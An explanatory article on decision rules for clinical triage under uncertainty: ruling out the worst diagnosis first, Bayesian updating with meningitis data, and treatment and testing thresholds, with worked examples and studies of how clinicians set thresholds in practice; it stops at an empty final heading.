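# Acting on the worst plausible diagnosis: decision rules for clinical triage under uncertainty

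## Triage, uncertain diagnosis and the advice to think of the worst first

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, usually before anyone has made a diagnosis. In an emergency department, a nurse normally does it soon after the patient arrives, but general practitioners, telephone advisers and computer programs do it too. The options are to send the patient home, have a clinician see them soon or immediately, or start treatment at once.

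Triage nurses work with little information. *Approach to the Undifferentiated Patient*, a teaching module for medical students by Tudor, Holt and Poznanski, lists what the nurse usually records: the main complaint, vital signs, past illnesses and operations, medicines, allergies and a brief history of the present illness. The nurse often uses this to decide whether the patient returns to the waiting room or goes straight in for evaluation. Many departments grade urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale from critical to very minor that Richard Wuerz and David Eitel developed in 1998.

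Such a short assessment can go wrong in two directions. Under-triage means assigning a patient a lower urgency than the condition requires, and over-triage means assigning a higher one. False reassurance is a form of under-triage in which someone tells a patient with a dangerous condition that it is safe to go home or wait. A nurse who moves every doubtful patient up a level will under-triage fewer people and over-triage more. To reduce both errors at the same time, the nurse needs better information.

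In *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making*, a catalogue of thirty biases and thinking errors in emergency medicine, Croskerry (2002) argued that triage multiplies clinicians' existing biases because they must judge so quickly. In his example, a triage nurse sends a patient with visual problems to the eye room when the real cause is methanol poisoning. The room then influences what the next doctor looks for.

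### A headache, a stiff neck and a mild fever

Suppose an adult arrives with a headache, a stiff neck and a mild fever, and no test results are back yet. The cause could be a viral illness, such as viral meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. It could also be bacterial meningitis, a more severe infection of the same membranes. A third possibility is subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding into the space around the brain, which can also stiffen the neck.

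Symptoms do not cleanly separate viral and bacterial meningitis. Viral meningitis typically causes headache, fever and neck stiffness, and according to the review *Headache Attributed to Infection*, it overlaps with the bacterial form but is usually milder. Doctors also cannot rely on seeing every typical symptom of bacterial meningitis. According to the hospital protocol *SOP: emergency workup in patients with suspected acute bacterial meningitis*, any single typical symptom is absent in about half of patients with the disease.

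A list of candidates like this one is a differential diagnosis. Doctors traditionally draw it up from the patient's symptoms and signs, then rule conditions in or out until one remains. Mandell explains in *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* that, ideally, each condition on the list also has an estimated probability of being the right one. The estimate before a given finding is the prior, or pre-test, probability. Bayes' rule updates it to account for the finding, which gives the posterior probability.

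The rule is easier to follow with real counts than as a formula. McGill, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Incidence, aetiology, and sequelae of viral meningitis in UK adults*, followed adults with suspected meningitis at 42 English hospitals between 2011 and 2014. They recorded whether the patient was confused in 1,077 cases, and 95 of those 1,077 patients had bacterial meningitis.

| | Bacterial meningitis | Everything else | Total |
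|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | 54 | 163 | 217 |
| Not confused | 41 | 819 | 860 |
| Total | 95 | 982 | 1,077 |

Before anyone asks about confusion, the probability of bacterial meningitis is 95 in 1,077, or about 9%. If the patient is confused, only the top row matters, and the probability becomes 54 in 217, about 25%. If the patient is thinking clearly it falls to 41 in 860, a little under 5%. Bayes' rule is the same arithmetic written with rates:

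posterior = (prior × rate of the finding in people with the disease) ÷ (overall rate of the finding)

Here that is 9% × 57% ÷ 20%, or 25% when calculated from the unrounded figures. Clinicians often prefer odds, the ratio of people with the disease to people without it. The prior odds are 95 to 982, roughly 1 to 10. Confusion is about 3.4 times as common in patients with bacterial meningitis as in the other patients, so it raises the odds to roughly 1 to 3.

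McGill and colleagues found a stiff neck in 42% of patients with bacterial meningitis, 65% of those with viral meningitis and 55% of those who turned out not to have meningitis. Within this group, a stiff neck slightly lowered the probability of bacterial meningitis, from about 1 in 12 to 1 in 15. Doctors already suspected meningitis in everyone in the study, and patients without a stiff neck were presumably included because something else about them was alarming. A finding that helped to select patients for the study does little to tell them apart afterwards, so this result doesn't mean that a stiff neck is reassuring.

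The prior probability of serious illness also depends on the setting. In interviews for *Identifying safe care processes when GPs work in or alongside emergency departments*, some general practitioners described admitting patients for investigation more readily in an emergency department than in their own practices, because serious illness is more common there. Bayes' rule supports this, since the same symptoms indicate a higher probability of serious illness where it is more common.

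So if the patient with the stiff neck is lucid, about 1 in 20 is a reasonable but rough first guess for bacterial meningitis in a hospital. McGill and colleagues found no cause in 267 of their 638 meningitis cases, and some of those may have been bacterial. The study gives no figure for subarachnoid haemorrhage, since most of the patients whom the researchers screened and left out were having a lumbar puncture to rule it out. Numbers this incomplete are normal in triage. Mandell advises care about rounding a very small probability down to zero, which clinicians sometimes do without noticing.

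### Worst first

Clinicians ordinarily rank possible diagnoses by likelihood. The habit is so strong that when emergency physicians tried diagnostic software in the interview study *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, they assumed that it listed the most probable diagnosis first, and doubted its usefulness when the order did not match their own impression.

*Pediatric Emergency Medicine Approach* (Koyfman and Long, 2025) contrasts the medical student's list, which puts the most likely conditions first, with the emergency department's "the worst first". Medical slang calls common diseases horses and rare ones zebras, but emergency doctors are meant to watch for lions, tigers and bears, the relatively rare diseases that can kill. *Emergency Medicine Decision-Making* (2025), from the same book, contrasts specialties that play to win, by getting the diagnosis right,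 with emergency medicine, which plays not to lose.

Croskerry called the method "rule out worst-case scenario". For each common complaint, the physician remembers about five diagnoses to exclude before the patient leaves. For chest pain, his five are unstable angina, heart attack, a tear in the aorta, a collapsed lung with air trapped under pressure, and inflammation of the sac around the heart. *How to think like an emergency care provider* (Al-Azri, 2020) lists ten for headache, starting with meningitis and subarachnoid haemorrhage and including carbon monoxide poisoning and brain tumour.

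Croskerry calls the opposite strategy "playing the odds", which means deciding that a patient does not have the dangerous disease because it is rare, without evidence that excludes it. He concedes that this works more often than not, since benign conditions vastly outnumber serious ones. But it can fail when a serious condition resembles a benign one. In its early stages, for example, a tear in the aorta can look like constipation. He suspects that doctors play the odds more when they are tired.

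The case for considering the worst diagnosis first rests on the harm a mistake could do, so a doctor can accept the usual estimates of how likely each diagnosis is and still consider them in a different order. *Developing a Case-Specific Differential Diagnosis* (2008), a chapter for students from the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine, gives the example of a 71-year-old man with pain in his right side. A kidney stone is much more likely than an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, but the aneurysm is still the most important condition to consider.

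The definition of "worst" should account for whether treatment helps as well as how deadly a disease is, because finding an untreatable disease an hour sooner changes nothing. Safari, Mohamed and He (2026), in *Axioms of Diagnostic Urgency*, propose scoring each diagnosis on how bad the outcome is if doctors miss it, how permanent the damage is, how much harm timely treatment prevents, and how fast the treatment loses its effect. They score the last item as 1 ÷ (1 + h), where h is the treatment's half-life, the number of hours in which it loses half its effectiveness. A half-life of two hours scores 0.33, and one of two days scores 0.02. Subarachnoid haemorrhage, which they say kills about 35% of patients, would be near the top of such a scale, and tension headache near the bottom.

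Their score ranked 28 emergencies above 14 less acute conditions in about 96% of pairings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the three researchers themselves decided which conditions counted as emergencies, and they say they have not yet validated the score as a clinical rule. Usefully, they keep probability out of the urgency score and suggest multiplying the two afterwards. A diagnosis can then be rated both very urgent and very improbable, which is the combination that makes triage hard.

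Thinking of the worst first has known drawbacks. Croskerry notes that a doctor's mental list depends on personal experience, so one memorable case can lead to many unnecessary tests. He also describes how a doctor who gives every explanation for a sharp chest pain the same prior probability tests for a clot in the lung more often than the facts warrant, then overestimates its likelihood after seeing the result. SAEM adds that a clinician focused on ruling out life-threatening diseases may diagnose less common, non-critical ones late or miss them.

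### Consider it, test for it, or treat it

Much of the argument over this teaching arises because its slogan, "Assume the worst", has more than one meaning. Keith Wrenn and Corey Slovis included it in their ten commandments of emergency medicine in 1991. *Revisiting the Ten Commandments of Emergency Medicine* (Evans and Slovis, 2021) kept the wording and explained it as a duty not to miss a dangerous diagnosis, even if the doctor never finds the correct one. The emergency-medicine website LITFL lists it as "Assume the worst: rule out serious disease". But a doctor who assumes bacterial meningitis gives antibiotics, while a doctor who rules it out orders a lumbar puncture, which draws fluid from the lower back with a needle. An unnamed reader objected in the margin of one online copy of Evans and Slovis that always considering the worst is fine, but assuming it leads to massive over-testing.

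On the mildest reading, the advice is to consider the worst diagnosis. This requires only that the disease can cause the complaint, with no estimate of its probability. In a teaching abstract in *HCA Healthcare Graduate Medical Education 2026 Research Days* (2026), an instructor of emergency-medicine interns has them name about five life-threatening conditions for every complaint, to be considered "even if you don't test for it", before they turn to the most likely diagnosis. This takes some thought and a few extra questions. For the patient with the stiff neck, it might mean asking whether the headache came on in seconds, as a bleed often does. Considering the worst diagnosis can also change what clinicians tell patients when they leave. The general practitioners in the emergency-department interviews described "safety netting", which means telling people which worsening symptoms to watch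 for and when to seek further help.

Testing is a bigger step, because tests take time and can cause harm, and a positive result may be false. Mandell says a clinician should test only if the result will affect management, now or later. Judging this requires some idea of the probability of disease before the test. Tudor and colleagues illustrate this with the Wells score, which adds up points for signs and risk factors of a clot in the lung. At 4 points or fewer, a negative D-dimer blood test is enough to exclude the clot without a scan. Above 4 points, the probability stays too high even after a negative D-dimer, so the patient needs imaging. The feared disease is the same in both groups, but how far the doctor goes to look for it depends on the evidence already in hand.

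Treating a patient as if the worst diagnosis were true requires the strongest evidence, at least when the treatment is dangerous. The doctor has to compare the probability of the disease with the treatment threshold, which depends on how much treatment helps patients who have the disease and harms those who don't. Doctors often treat suspected bacterial meningitis before they have confirmed it. McGill and colleagues report that patients with suspected viral meningitis commonly receive antibiotics until doctors have excluded the bacterial disease, which can lengthen their hospital stay.

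When more than one possible diagnosis is life-threatening, the advice to "treat for the worst" is incomplete unless the doctor considers each dangerous disease separately. Croskerry points out that a tear in the aorta can mimic a heart attack, even on the electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity). A doctor in a hurry may then treat for a heart attack with a clot-dissolving drug, with catastrophic results. The patient with the stiff neck also has two dangerous possible diagnoses, and antibiotics do nothing for a bleed.

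Tudor and colleagues' main teaching case illustrates all of this in one visit. An urgent-care doctor sends a 69-year-old woman to the emergency department with pain in the upper right of her abdomen and suspected gallbladder disease. The emergency team lists the threats to life first and includes a blocked heart artery, based on little more than her age, sex and complaint. Her pain is in the wrong place for a typical heart attack, and the urgent-care ECG was normal. Her abdomen is not tender when pressed, which makes gallbladder disease less likely. Then she starts to sweat and her pulse drops from 76 to 56. The team makes a new ECG the priority, and it shows a heart attack. They give aspirin and call in the team that reopens arteries only after seeing that result.

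If the doctors had treated her for a heart attack on arrival, when her complaint was abdominal pain, they would have been right, but the same decision would have been wrong for most patients like her. If they had never considered a heart attack, they might have sent her for a gallbladder scan. They moved from one step to the next because the probability of a heart attack changed, but the case doesn't show how large a change each step needs. The same problem arises with the patient who has a headache, stiff neck and mild fever, before any results are back. How probable must the severe diagnosis be before doctors should consider it, test for it, or treat it as true?

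## The probability above which to treat for the severe diagnosis

The standard method for setting a treatment threshold comes from *Therapeutic Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1975). It shows how to calculate the threshold for a doctor who has done all the appropriate investigations and still does not know whether the patient has the disease. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above the threshold and withhold treatment if it is below. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of testing first.

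### Deriving the threshold

The patient either has the disease or does not, and the doctor either treats or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number for how good it is for the patient.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Do not treat | U3 | U4 |

Let p be the posterior probability of the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the average result of each choice as follows:

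Treating: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

Not treating: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

The doctor should treat when the first figure is larger. Collecting the terms for patients with the disease on one side, and for those without it on the other, gives:

p × (U1 − U3) > (1 − p) × (U4 − U2)

The bracket on the left is the benefit B, which is what treatment gains for a patient who has the disease. The bracket on the right is the harm H, which is what treatment costs a patient who does not. So treating is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or in terms of odds, when p ÷ (1 − p) is greater than H ÷ B. To turn odds back into a probability, as Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, reminds students, add the numerator to the denominator. The rule is then:

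treat if p > H ÷ (H + B)

B is the gain from treating patients who have the disease minus the harm from side effects, which these patients suffer too.

The rule maximises the average outcome. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, responds to the objection that no patient is average by arguing that doctors cannot be right every time, so they should choose the strategy that produces the most good outcomes over a lifetime of decisions. The chapter puts the threshold at 50% when B and H are equal, and says it may be under 10% for a safe and useful treatment, such as antibiotics for pneumonia that began outside hospital. It also reports that many physicians say they would give blood thinners at a probability of only 5 to 10% to a patient with a suspected clot in the lung who is allergic to the dye that the definitive scan requires.

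### The same threshold as a cost ratio

The treatment threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. If a clinician considers one missed case as bad as ten unnecessary treatments, the ratio is 10 to 1 and the threshold is a probability of 1 in 11.

| Cost ratio (B to H) | Treatment threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 10 to 1 | 9.1% |
| 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 99 to 1 | 1% |

If the treatment threshold is 9%, then 91% of patients exactly at the threshold are free of the disease. The share is lower among all treated patients, because the others have a higher probability of disease. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* makes this point about a calculated threshold of 12% for treating tuberculosis in Rwanda, where most patients have either a low or a high probability of the disease and few are near 12%.

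In *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) think few clinicians use the 1975 method because it requires a value for every outcome in advance. They propose starting from the patient's probability of illness, p, and working out how bad failing to treat would have to be, relative to treating needlessly, to justify treatment. That ratio is (1 − p) ÷ p, so at a probability of 20%, failing to treat must be at least four times as bad as treating needlessly. Their main example is a healthy 35-year-old woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her is at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They suggest making this judgement separately for illness, public health (including antibiotic resistance) and money, and thinking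 harder only if the answers disagree.

The arithmetic is the same, so this still requires a value judgement. But at the bedside, it is probably easier to judge whether one outcome is at least 16 times as bad as the other than to put a value on each.

### The patient with the stiff neck

For the adult with a headache, a stiff neck and a mild fever, it is easier to work with losses, where a higher number means a worse outcome. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from a study, and a different department could reasonably choose others.

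| Action | Viral illness | Bacterial meningitis | Subarachnoid haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 15 | 48 |
| Scan and neurosurgical care | 3 | 55 | 20 |

If we leave out haemorrhage for now and compare only meningitis with viral illness, B is 60 − 15 = 45 and H is 2 − 0 = 2. The threshold is 2 ÷ 47, or 4.3%, and the ratio of B to H is 22.5 to 1.

By McGill and colleagues' figures, a confused patient has about a 25% probability of the severe diagnosis, far above this threshold, while a lucid patient has a little under 5%, only just above it. If the harm of needless antibiotics were rated 3 instead of 2, the threshold would be 6.3% and the lucid patient would fall below it. For the lucid patient, the formula mostly shows that the decision is close, and a doctor who treats may disagree only slightly with one who sends the patient home.

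With three diagnoses there is no single B or H, because each treatment helps with a different disease. The doctor instead has to calculate the expected loss of each action by multiplying its loss under each diagnosis by the probability of that diagnosis and adding the results. If the probabilities are 94% for viral illness, 3% for meningitis and 3% for haemorrhage, the expected loss of giving antibiotics is 0.94 × 2 + 0.03 × 15 + 0.03 × 48 = 3.77.

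| Viral / meningitis / haemorrhage | Send home | Antibiotics | Scan and neurosurgical care | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% / 3% / 3% | 3.30 | 3.77 | 5.07 | Send home |
| 90% / 7% / 3% | 5.70 | 4.29 | 7.15 | Antibiotics |
| 87% / 3% / 10% | 6.80 | 6.99 | 6.26 | Scan and neurosurgical care |

In the first row, the patient has a 6% chance of a disease that can kill, above the 4.3% threshold, yet sending them home has the lowest expected loss. Neither treatment does much for both diseases, so it is a mistake to add up the probabilities of the dangerous diagnoses and compare the total with one threshold. Few emergency doctors would send this patient home, partly because they can test first. They could also combine the two treatments, which the table leaves out to keep the trade-off simple.

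Moving four percentage points of probability from viral illness to meningitis makes antibiotics the best action. Doctors can rarely estimate a probability that precisely, and when they distrust their estimates they may prefer a rule that doesn't depend on them. In the third row haemorrhage is more likely, but this doesn't strengthen the case for antibiotics, which do almost nothing for a bleed.

A simulation of a similar problem supports comparing each diagnosis with its own threshold. *Does introduction of thresholds in decision aids benefit the patient* (2012) modelled patients with HIV and a headache in a developing country, where the candidate diagnoses were three kinds of meningitis, toxoplasmosis (a brain infection) and malaria. One decision aid compared all the diseases with their thresholds in parallel. It caught 92% of cases and correctly cleared 65% of people without disease, while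 an aid that took the diseases one at a time caught 47% and cleared 85%. The parallel aid did the least harm overall, and the one-at-a-time aid did 1.56 times as much. The inputs came from the literature and expert opinion, and according to the paper, the parallel method may do less well where fewer of the candidate diseases are deadly.

### What lowers the threshold

Clinicians often learn that the threshold should be lower for a severe disease. According to the tuberculosis paper with the Rwandan figure, severity lowers the threshold, as do contagiousness and treatment that is effective, well tolerated and affordable. But severity affects the threshold only through B, the difference that treatment makes.

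Suppose a disease has a loss of 90 whether or not the doctor treats it. B is then 0 and the threshold is H ÷ H, or 100%, so the disease's severity gives no reason to treat, even when the diagnosis is nearly certain. If treatment instead reduces the loss from 90 to 88 and H is 2, the threshold is 50%. A much milder disease, for which the same treatment reduces the loss from 20 to 2, has a threshold of 10%, so doctors should treat it on far weaker evidence. Severity still limits how large B can be, because treatment cannot prevent more harm than the disease would do.

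An untreatable disease can still be worth diagnosing. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* uses the broader term "decision threshold" because doctors also have to decide when to tell a patient about an untreatable disease and when to refer someone to a better-equipped hospital. These actions have their own benefits and harms. In triage the action is often a referral, so B is what the patient gains by being seen sooner.

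B also depends on what would happen without immediate treatment. In triage, the alternative is usually to treat later, if the patient gets worse and comes back. If the patient with the stiff neck goes home with clear instructions and would return early enough for antibiotics to achieve half their benefit, B falls from 45 to 22.5 and the threshold rises from 4.3% to 8.2%. If treatment loses its effect within an hour or two, as in the short half-lives that Safari and colleagues score as most urgent, later treatment helps very little and the threshold stays low. Contagion also raises B if the clinician counts the people whom treatment would protect from infection. Similarly, H in a crowded department includes the delay to other patients.

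### When treatment may fail

Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list the assumptions behind the formula in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary written about 25 years after the 1975 paper. The formula assumes that the patient has one illness or none and that a well-defined, effective treatment exists. The first assumption already fails for the patient with the stiff neck, and the second fails for many real treatments.

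Felder and Mayrhofer, in their textbook *Medical Decision Making*, call the chance that treatment fails the therapeutic risk. Because of this risk, even a doctor who is sure of the diagnosis should treat only if success is probable enough. For example, if an operation adds four years of life when it works and takes away one when it fails, the doctor should operate only if the chance of success is above 1 in 5. When the diagnosis is also uncertain, the possibility of failure reduces B, so the diagnosis must be more probable to justify treatment.

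Antibiotics are a good example, because bacteria become resistant to them. *A game theoretic approach reveals that discretizing clinical information can reduce antibiotic misuse* adds to the 1975 decision the chance that the drug works and the chance that it leads to a resistant infection in a patient who had no bacterial infection to begin with. Including the first reduces B, and including the second increases H. If antibiotics worked for only half of the patients with meningitis in the loss table, B would be 22.5, and the threshold would again be 8.2%.

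### Counting the disease twice

The formula also assumes that B does not depend on p. Djulbegovic and Hozo (2018) describe what goes wrong when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. Their example is a patient who has finished 6 to 12 months of treatment for a blood clot and must decide whether to continue with the blood thinner rivaroxaban. In a trial, clots returned in 7.1% of patients on placebo and 1.3% on the drug, a relative reduction of 81%. They put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%.

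If the "disease" is a new clot, and the benefit of treatment also includes the 7.1% risk of a new clot, the calculation is:

0.048 ÷ (0.812 × 0.071) = 83%

This would mean giving the drug only to patients who were 83% likely to have another clot, which no guideline recommends. The calculation counts the risk of a new clot twice, once as p and once inside B. Every patient in the trial already had the condition that puts them at risk, so Djulbegovic and colleagues set p to 1 and calculate how high the risk of another clot must be to justify treatment. The result is 0.048 ÷ 0.812, or 5.9%, which is close to the risk at which doctors treat in practice.

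The patient with the stiff neck either has meningitis on arrival or does not, so the 1975 formula applies. But a doctor could make a similar mistake by taking B, the benefit of treatment, from a study of everyone with suspected meningitis. If only 9% of them had the disease, B would appear to be about 4 instead of 45, and the threshold would rise from 4.3% to about 33%. Doctors should use a B measured only in people who have the disease.

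### Regret and fear of the worst

Another objection is that people don't decide by averaging. A doctor about to send a patient home may imagine learning the next day that it was meningitis. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) defines regret as the difference between the outcome of the chosen action and the outcome of the action that turned out to be right. The regret of not treating a patient who has the disease is U1 − U3, which is B. The regret of treating a patient who does not have it is U4 − U2, which is H. Minimising expected regret therefore gives the same threshold.

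Tsalatsanis and colleagues get the numbers for the formula differently, by asking the doctor to rate each kind of regret from 0 to 100. A doctor who answers 60 for failing to treat and 30 for treating needlessly has a threshold of 30 ÷ 90, or 33%. They mistakenly say that a doctor who would feel no regret about unnecessary treatment has a threshold of 100%. H is 0 for this doctor, so the formula gives 0%, and the doctor should treat on the slightest suspicion.

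Fujii and Osaki (2018), in *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, prove that people who are more sensitive to regret have lower thresholds if B is larger than H and doubling a loss more than doubles the regret. In their example, B is 0.45 and H is 0.2, so the ordinary threshold is about 31%. When regret grows with the cube of the loss and has a weight of 3, the threshold falls to about 20%. Someone with a 25% chance of serious illness would then seek treatment, but would not under the ordinary calculation. Fujii and Osaki consider it reasonable to assume that regret grows faster than the loss because this also explains why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. That is evidence about how people choose, but it doesn't show that doctors should treat more patients to avoid regret, since the patients bear the side effects.

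Aversion to risk also lowers the threshold, according to Felder and Mayrhofer, because treatment works somewhat like insurance against the worst outcome. Suppose a patient without the disease would live 20 years untreated and 19 years treated, and a patient with it would live 5 years untreated and 10 years treated. If every year counts equally, B is 5, H is 1 and the threshold is 17%. If each extra year is worth less than the one before, with a life valued at the square root of its length, the threshold is 11%. Krieger and Mayrhofer (2012), in *Patient Preferences and Treatment Thresholds under Diagnostic Risk*, found that people were risk-averse in a laboratory experiment on treatment decisions.

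### What clinicians do

Research on tuberculosis often finds that clinicians treat less than the plain formula recommends, although regret and risk aversion both predict that they would treat more. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* reviewed estimates of the threshold for patients with suspected tuberculosis but no bacteria visible in their sputum. The calculated threshold is about 2 to 3%, while clinicians' intuitive thresholds are between 20 and 50%.

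*Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* surveyed 242 young physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, and their factual errors explain little of the gap. They overestimated how often treatment kills, at 0.7% against 0.09% in the literature. But their own estimates of death and illness implied that failing to treat is 33 times as harmful as treating needlessly, which gives a threshold of about 3%. Published data gave a ratio of 16. When asked directly, the physicians put the ratio at 3, which gives a threshold of 25%. So their beliefs about the disease supported early treatment, and they were cautious only when they weighed the harms in their heads. They may have counted a harm that a doctor causes as worse than one that a doctor fails to prevent.

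Thresholds also depend on how panels are asked for them. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, panels weighed the harms of treating patients unnecessarily for drug-resistant tuberculosis against the harms of failing to treat those who had it, and their thresholds were about 50%. When some of the same panels judged fictional patient cases, the threshold was 36%. One panel's threshold fell from 61% to 52% when it repeated the exercise.

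*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested the formula more directly on 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians. The participants read about patients with a 50% chance of a clot in the lung. With the usual balance of benefit and harm, 40 of the 41 would treat. When the researchers made treatment less favourable, only 16 would, although the formula still recommended it and the participants had read the rule beforehand. They responded to benefit and harm as a threshold model predicts, but their thresholds differed from the calculated ones.

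In that less favourable case, thresholds based on each participant's own ratings of regret matched 31 of the 41 decisions. Across all the cases, a third model that mixed calculation with intuition did best. These results are weaker evidence against the 1975 formula than they appear, because the physicians may have accepted the rule and disagreed about the values of B and H. Tsalatsanis and colleagues showed that the simple regret threshold is the same formula with the doctor's own numbers for B and H, while the standard version used one published ratio for everyone.

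### Whose values

Doctors' treatment thresholds vary with where they work. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 clinicians online cases with randomly varied probabilities of disease. US physicians were ready to treat a suspected heart problem at a probability of 76%, and Swiss physicians at 58%. For pneumonia the US threshold was lower, at 48% against 64%, though that difference could be chance. These thresholds are high partly because the clinicians could also order tests. Ebell and colleagues think differences between the two healthcare systems may explain the results. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that researchers still have no agreed method for setting a treatment threshold, and notes that the threshold depends on how individual clinicians and informed patients weigh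 risks and benefits.

There is a strong case for using the patient's values, because the patient experiences both B and H. In the blood-thinner example, most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold from 5.9% to 4.4%. Some consider a clot 22 times as bad as a bleed, which lowers the threshold to 0.3%. A guideline with a single threshold will be wrong for many of these patients even if its medical facts are correct.

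The National Academies chapter describes a man with painful chronic pancreatitis whose surgeons were reluctant to operate because of the 5% death rate. He said that 20 years with the pain were worth 12 years without it. His internists used that answer to calculate that he could expect the equivalent of 16.8 healthy years with surgery and 12 without. The 16.8 seems to leave out deaths from the operation, but including them still gives about 16. The surgeons agreed to operate.

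Emergency departments rarely have time to ask patients how they value the possible outcomes, and a confused patient with possible meningitis cannot answer. In those cases the doctor or the guideline has to supply the values. A lucid patient can take part in the decision. If several days in hospital on a drip would be three times as bad for this patient as the loss table assumes, H is 6 and the threshold is about 12%. The patient could then reasonably decline the antibiotics at a 5% chance of meningitis.

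## When to test instead of treating or reassuring

Besides treating or not treating, a doctor can often run a test and act on the result. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* describes how this changes the decision about a feverish child in a country where malaria is common. Without a test, fever alone justifies treatment, because malaria can kill young children and the drugs are effective and affordable. When a rapid test is available, there are two thresholds instead of a single treatment threshold.

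Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test, and treat only if the result is positive.

### Deriving the two thresholds

The calculation uses the test's sensitivity (Se), the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity (Sp), the share of people without the disease who test negative. It also uses R, the average harm the test itself causes per person tested.

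Take sending the patient home untreated as the starting point. If the doctor tests and treats only the positives, patients with the disease gain B when the test catches it, patients without it lose H when the result is falsely positive, and everyone loses R. The average gains are:

Test first: p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H − R

Treat at once: p × B − (1 − p) × H

Testing is better than sending the patient home when the first line is above zero. Solving for p gives:

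testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + R] ÷ [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

Testing is better than treating at once when the first line is larger than the second, which happens when p is below:

test-treatment threshold = [Sp × H − R] ÷ [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

For the patient with the stiff neck, B is 45 and H is 2 if we consider only meningitis and viral illness. Suppose, again for illustration, that a test for bacterial meningitis has a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 80% and a harm of 0.1 on the same scale. The testing threshold is then 0.5 ÷ 43.15, or 1.2%, and the test-treatment threshold is 1.5 ÷ 3.85, or 39%.

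The lucid patient's probability of about 5% and the confused patient's of about 25% both fall between the two thresholds. For the lucid patient, treating at once and sending the patient home have similar expected losses, 2.65 and 3.00, and testing first lowers the loss to 1.34. Testing helps the confused patient less, lowering the loss from 5.25 for treating at once to 4.71. A test helps most when the probability is near the treatment threshold, where treating and sending the patient home have nearly equal expected losses.

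The meningitis test also helps the patient with a 3% chance of meningitis and a 3% chance of a bleed, for whom going home had the lowest expected loss. If false positives are as common in patients with a bleed as in those with a viral illness, the test lowers the expected loss from 3.30 to 2.48. The doctor would still need another test for the bleed.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains the two thresholds with Bayes' rule. If R is zero, a positive result raises a patient at the testing threshold exactly to the treatment threshold, and a negative result lowers a patient at the test-treatment threshold to the same point. In the meningitis example, a positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.9% to 4.3%, and a negative result lowers it from 42% to 4.3%. Below 0.9% or above 42%, neither result would change what the doctor should do.

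A harmful test raises the testing threshold and lowers the treatment threshold, which narrows the range of probabilities where testing is the best choice. The tuberculosis review leaves the test's harm, R, out of its formulas but warns that an invasive test may not be worthwhile for a patient only just above the testing threshold. In the meningitis example, where needless antibiotics have a harm of 2, the doctor should never use the test if R were above about 1.4.

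### When waiting for the result does harm

These formulas assume that patients with the disease lose nothing while they wait for the result. If delaying treatment until after a positive test reduces its benefit from B to B − D, then B − D replaces B in the formula for the testing threshold, and Se × D is added to the denominator of the formula for the test-treatment threshold.

| Cost of the delay to a patient with meningitis (D) | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
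|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 39% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 17% |
| 13 | 1.6% | 9.3% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| 33 | 4.2% | 4.3% |

The delay mostly affects the upper threshold. If it removes even 5 of the 45 units of benefit, the confused patient should have antibiotics immediately. A loss of 13 units corresponds to a one-hour wait for a treatment that loses half its effect every two hours. The lucid patient should have the test first in every row except the last, where the range in which testing makes sense has almost disappeared.

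Doctors can also take the samples, give the first dose of antibiotics, and stop treatment if the result is negative. If a needless first dose has a harm of 0.5, this is better than waiting for the result when a patient has a 5% chance of meningitis and the harm from delay would be more than 8. At a 25% chance, that threshold falls to about 1.3. This supports the common practice of giving antibiotics until doctors have excluded bacterial meningitis.

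The patient's condition matters for the same reason. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the treatment threshold can change as the patient improves or deteriorates. The tuberculosis review reports a study in which clinicians judged online cases of patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The researchers estimated treatment thresholds from the answers, then calculated the testing and test-treatment thresholds for a rapid genetic test. These were 8.2% and 97% for a stable patient in hospital, and 0.08% and 23% for an unstable one. For an unstable patient with possible tuberculous meningitis, all the thresholds were zero, so these clinicians would treat on any suspicion.

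### Why a blood test can harm a low-risk patient

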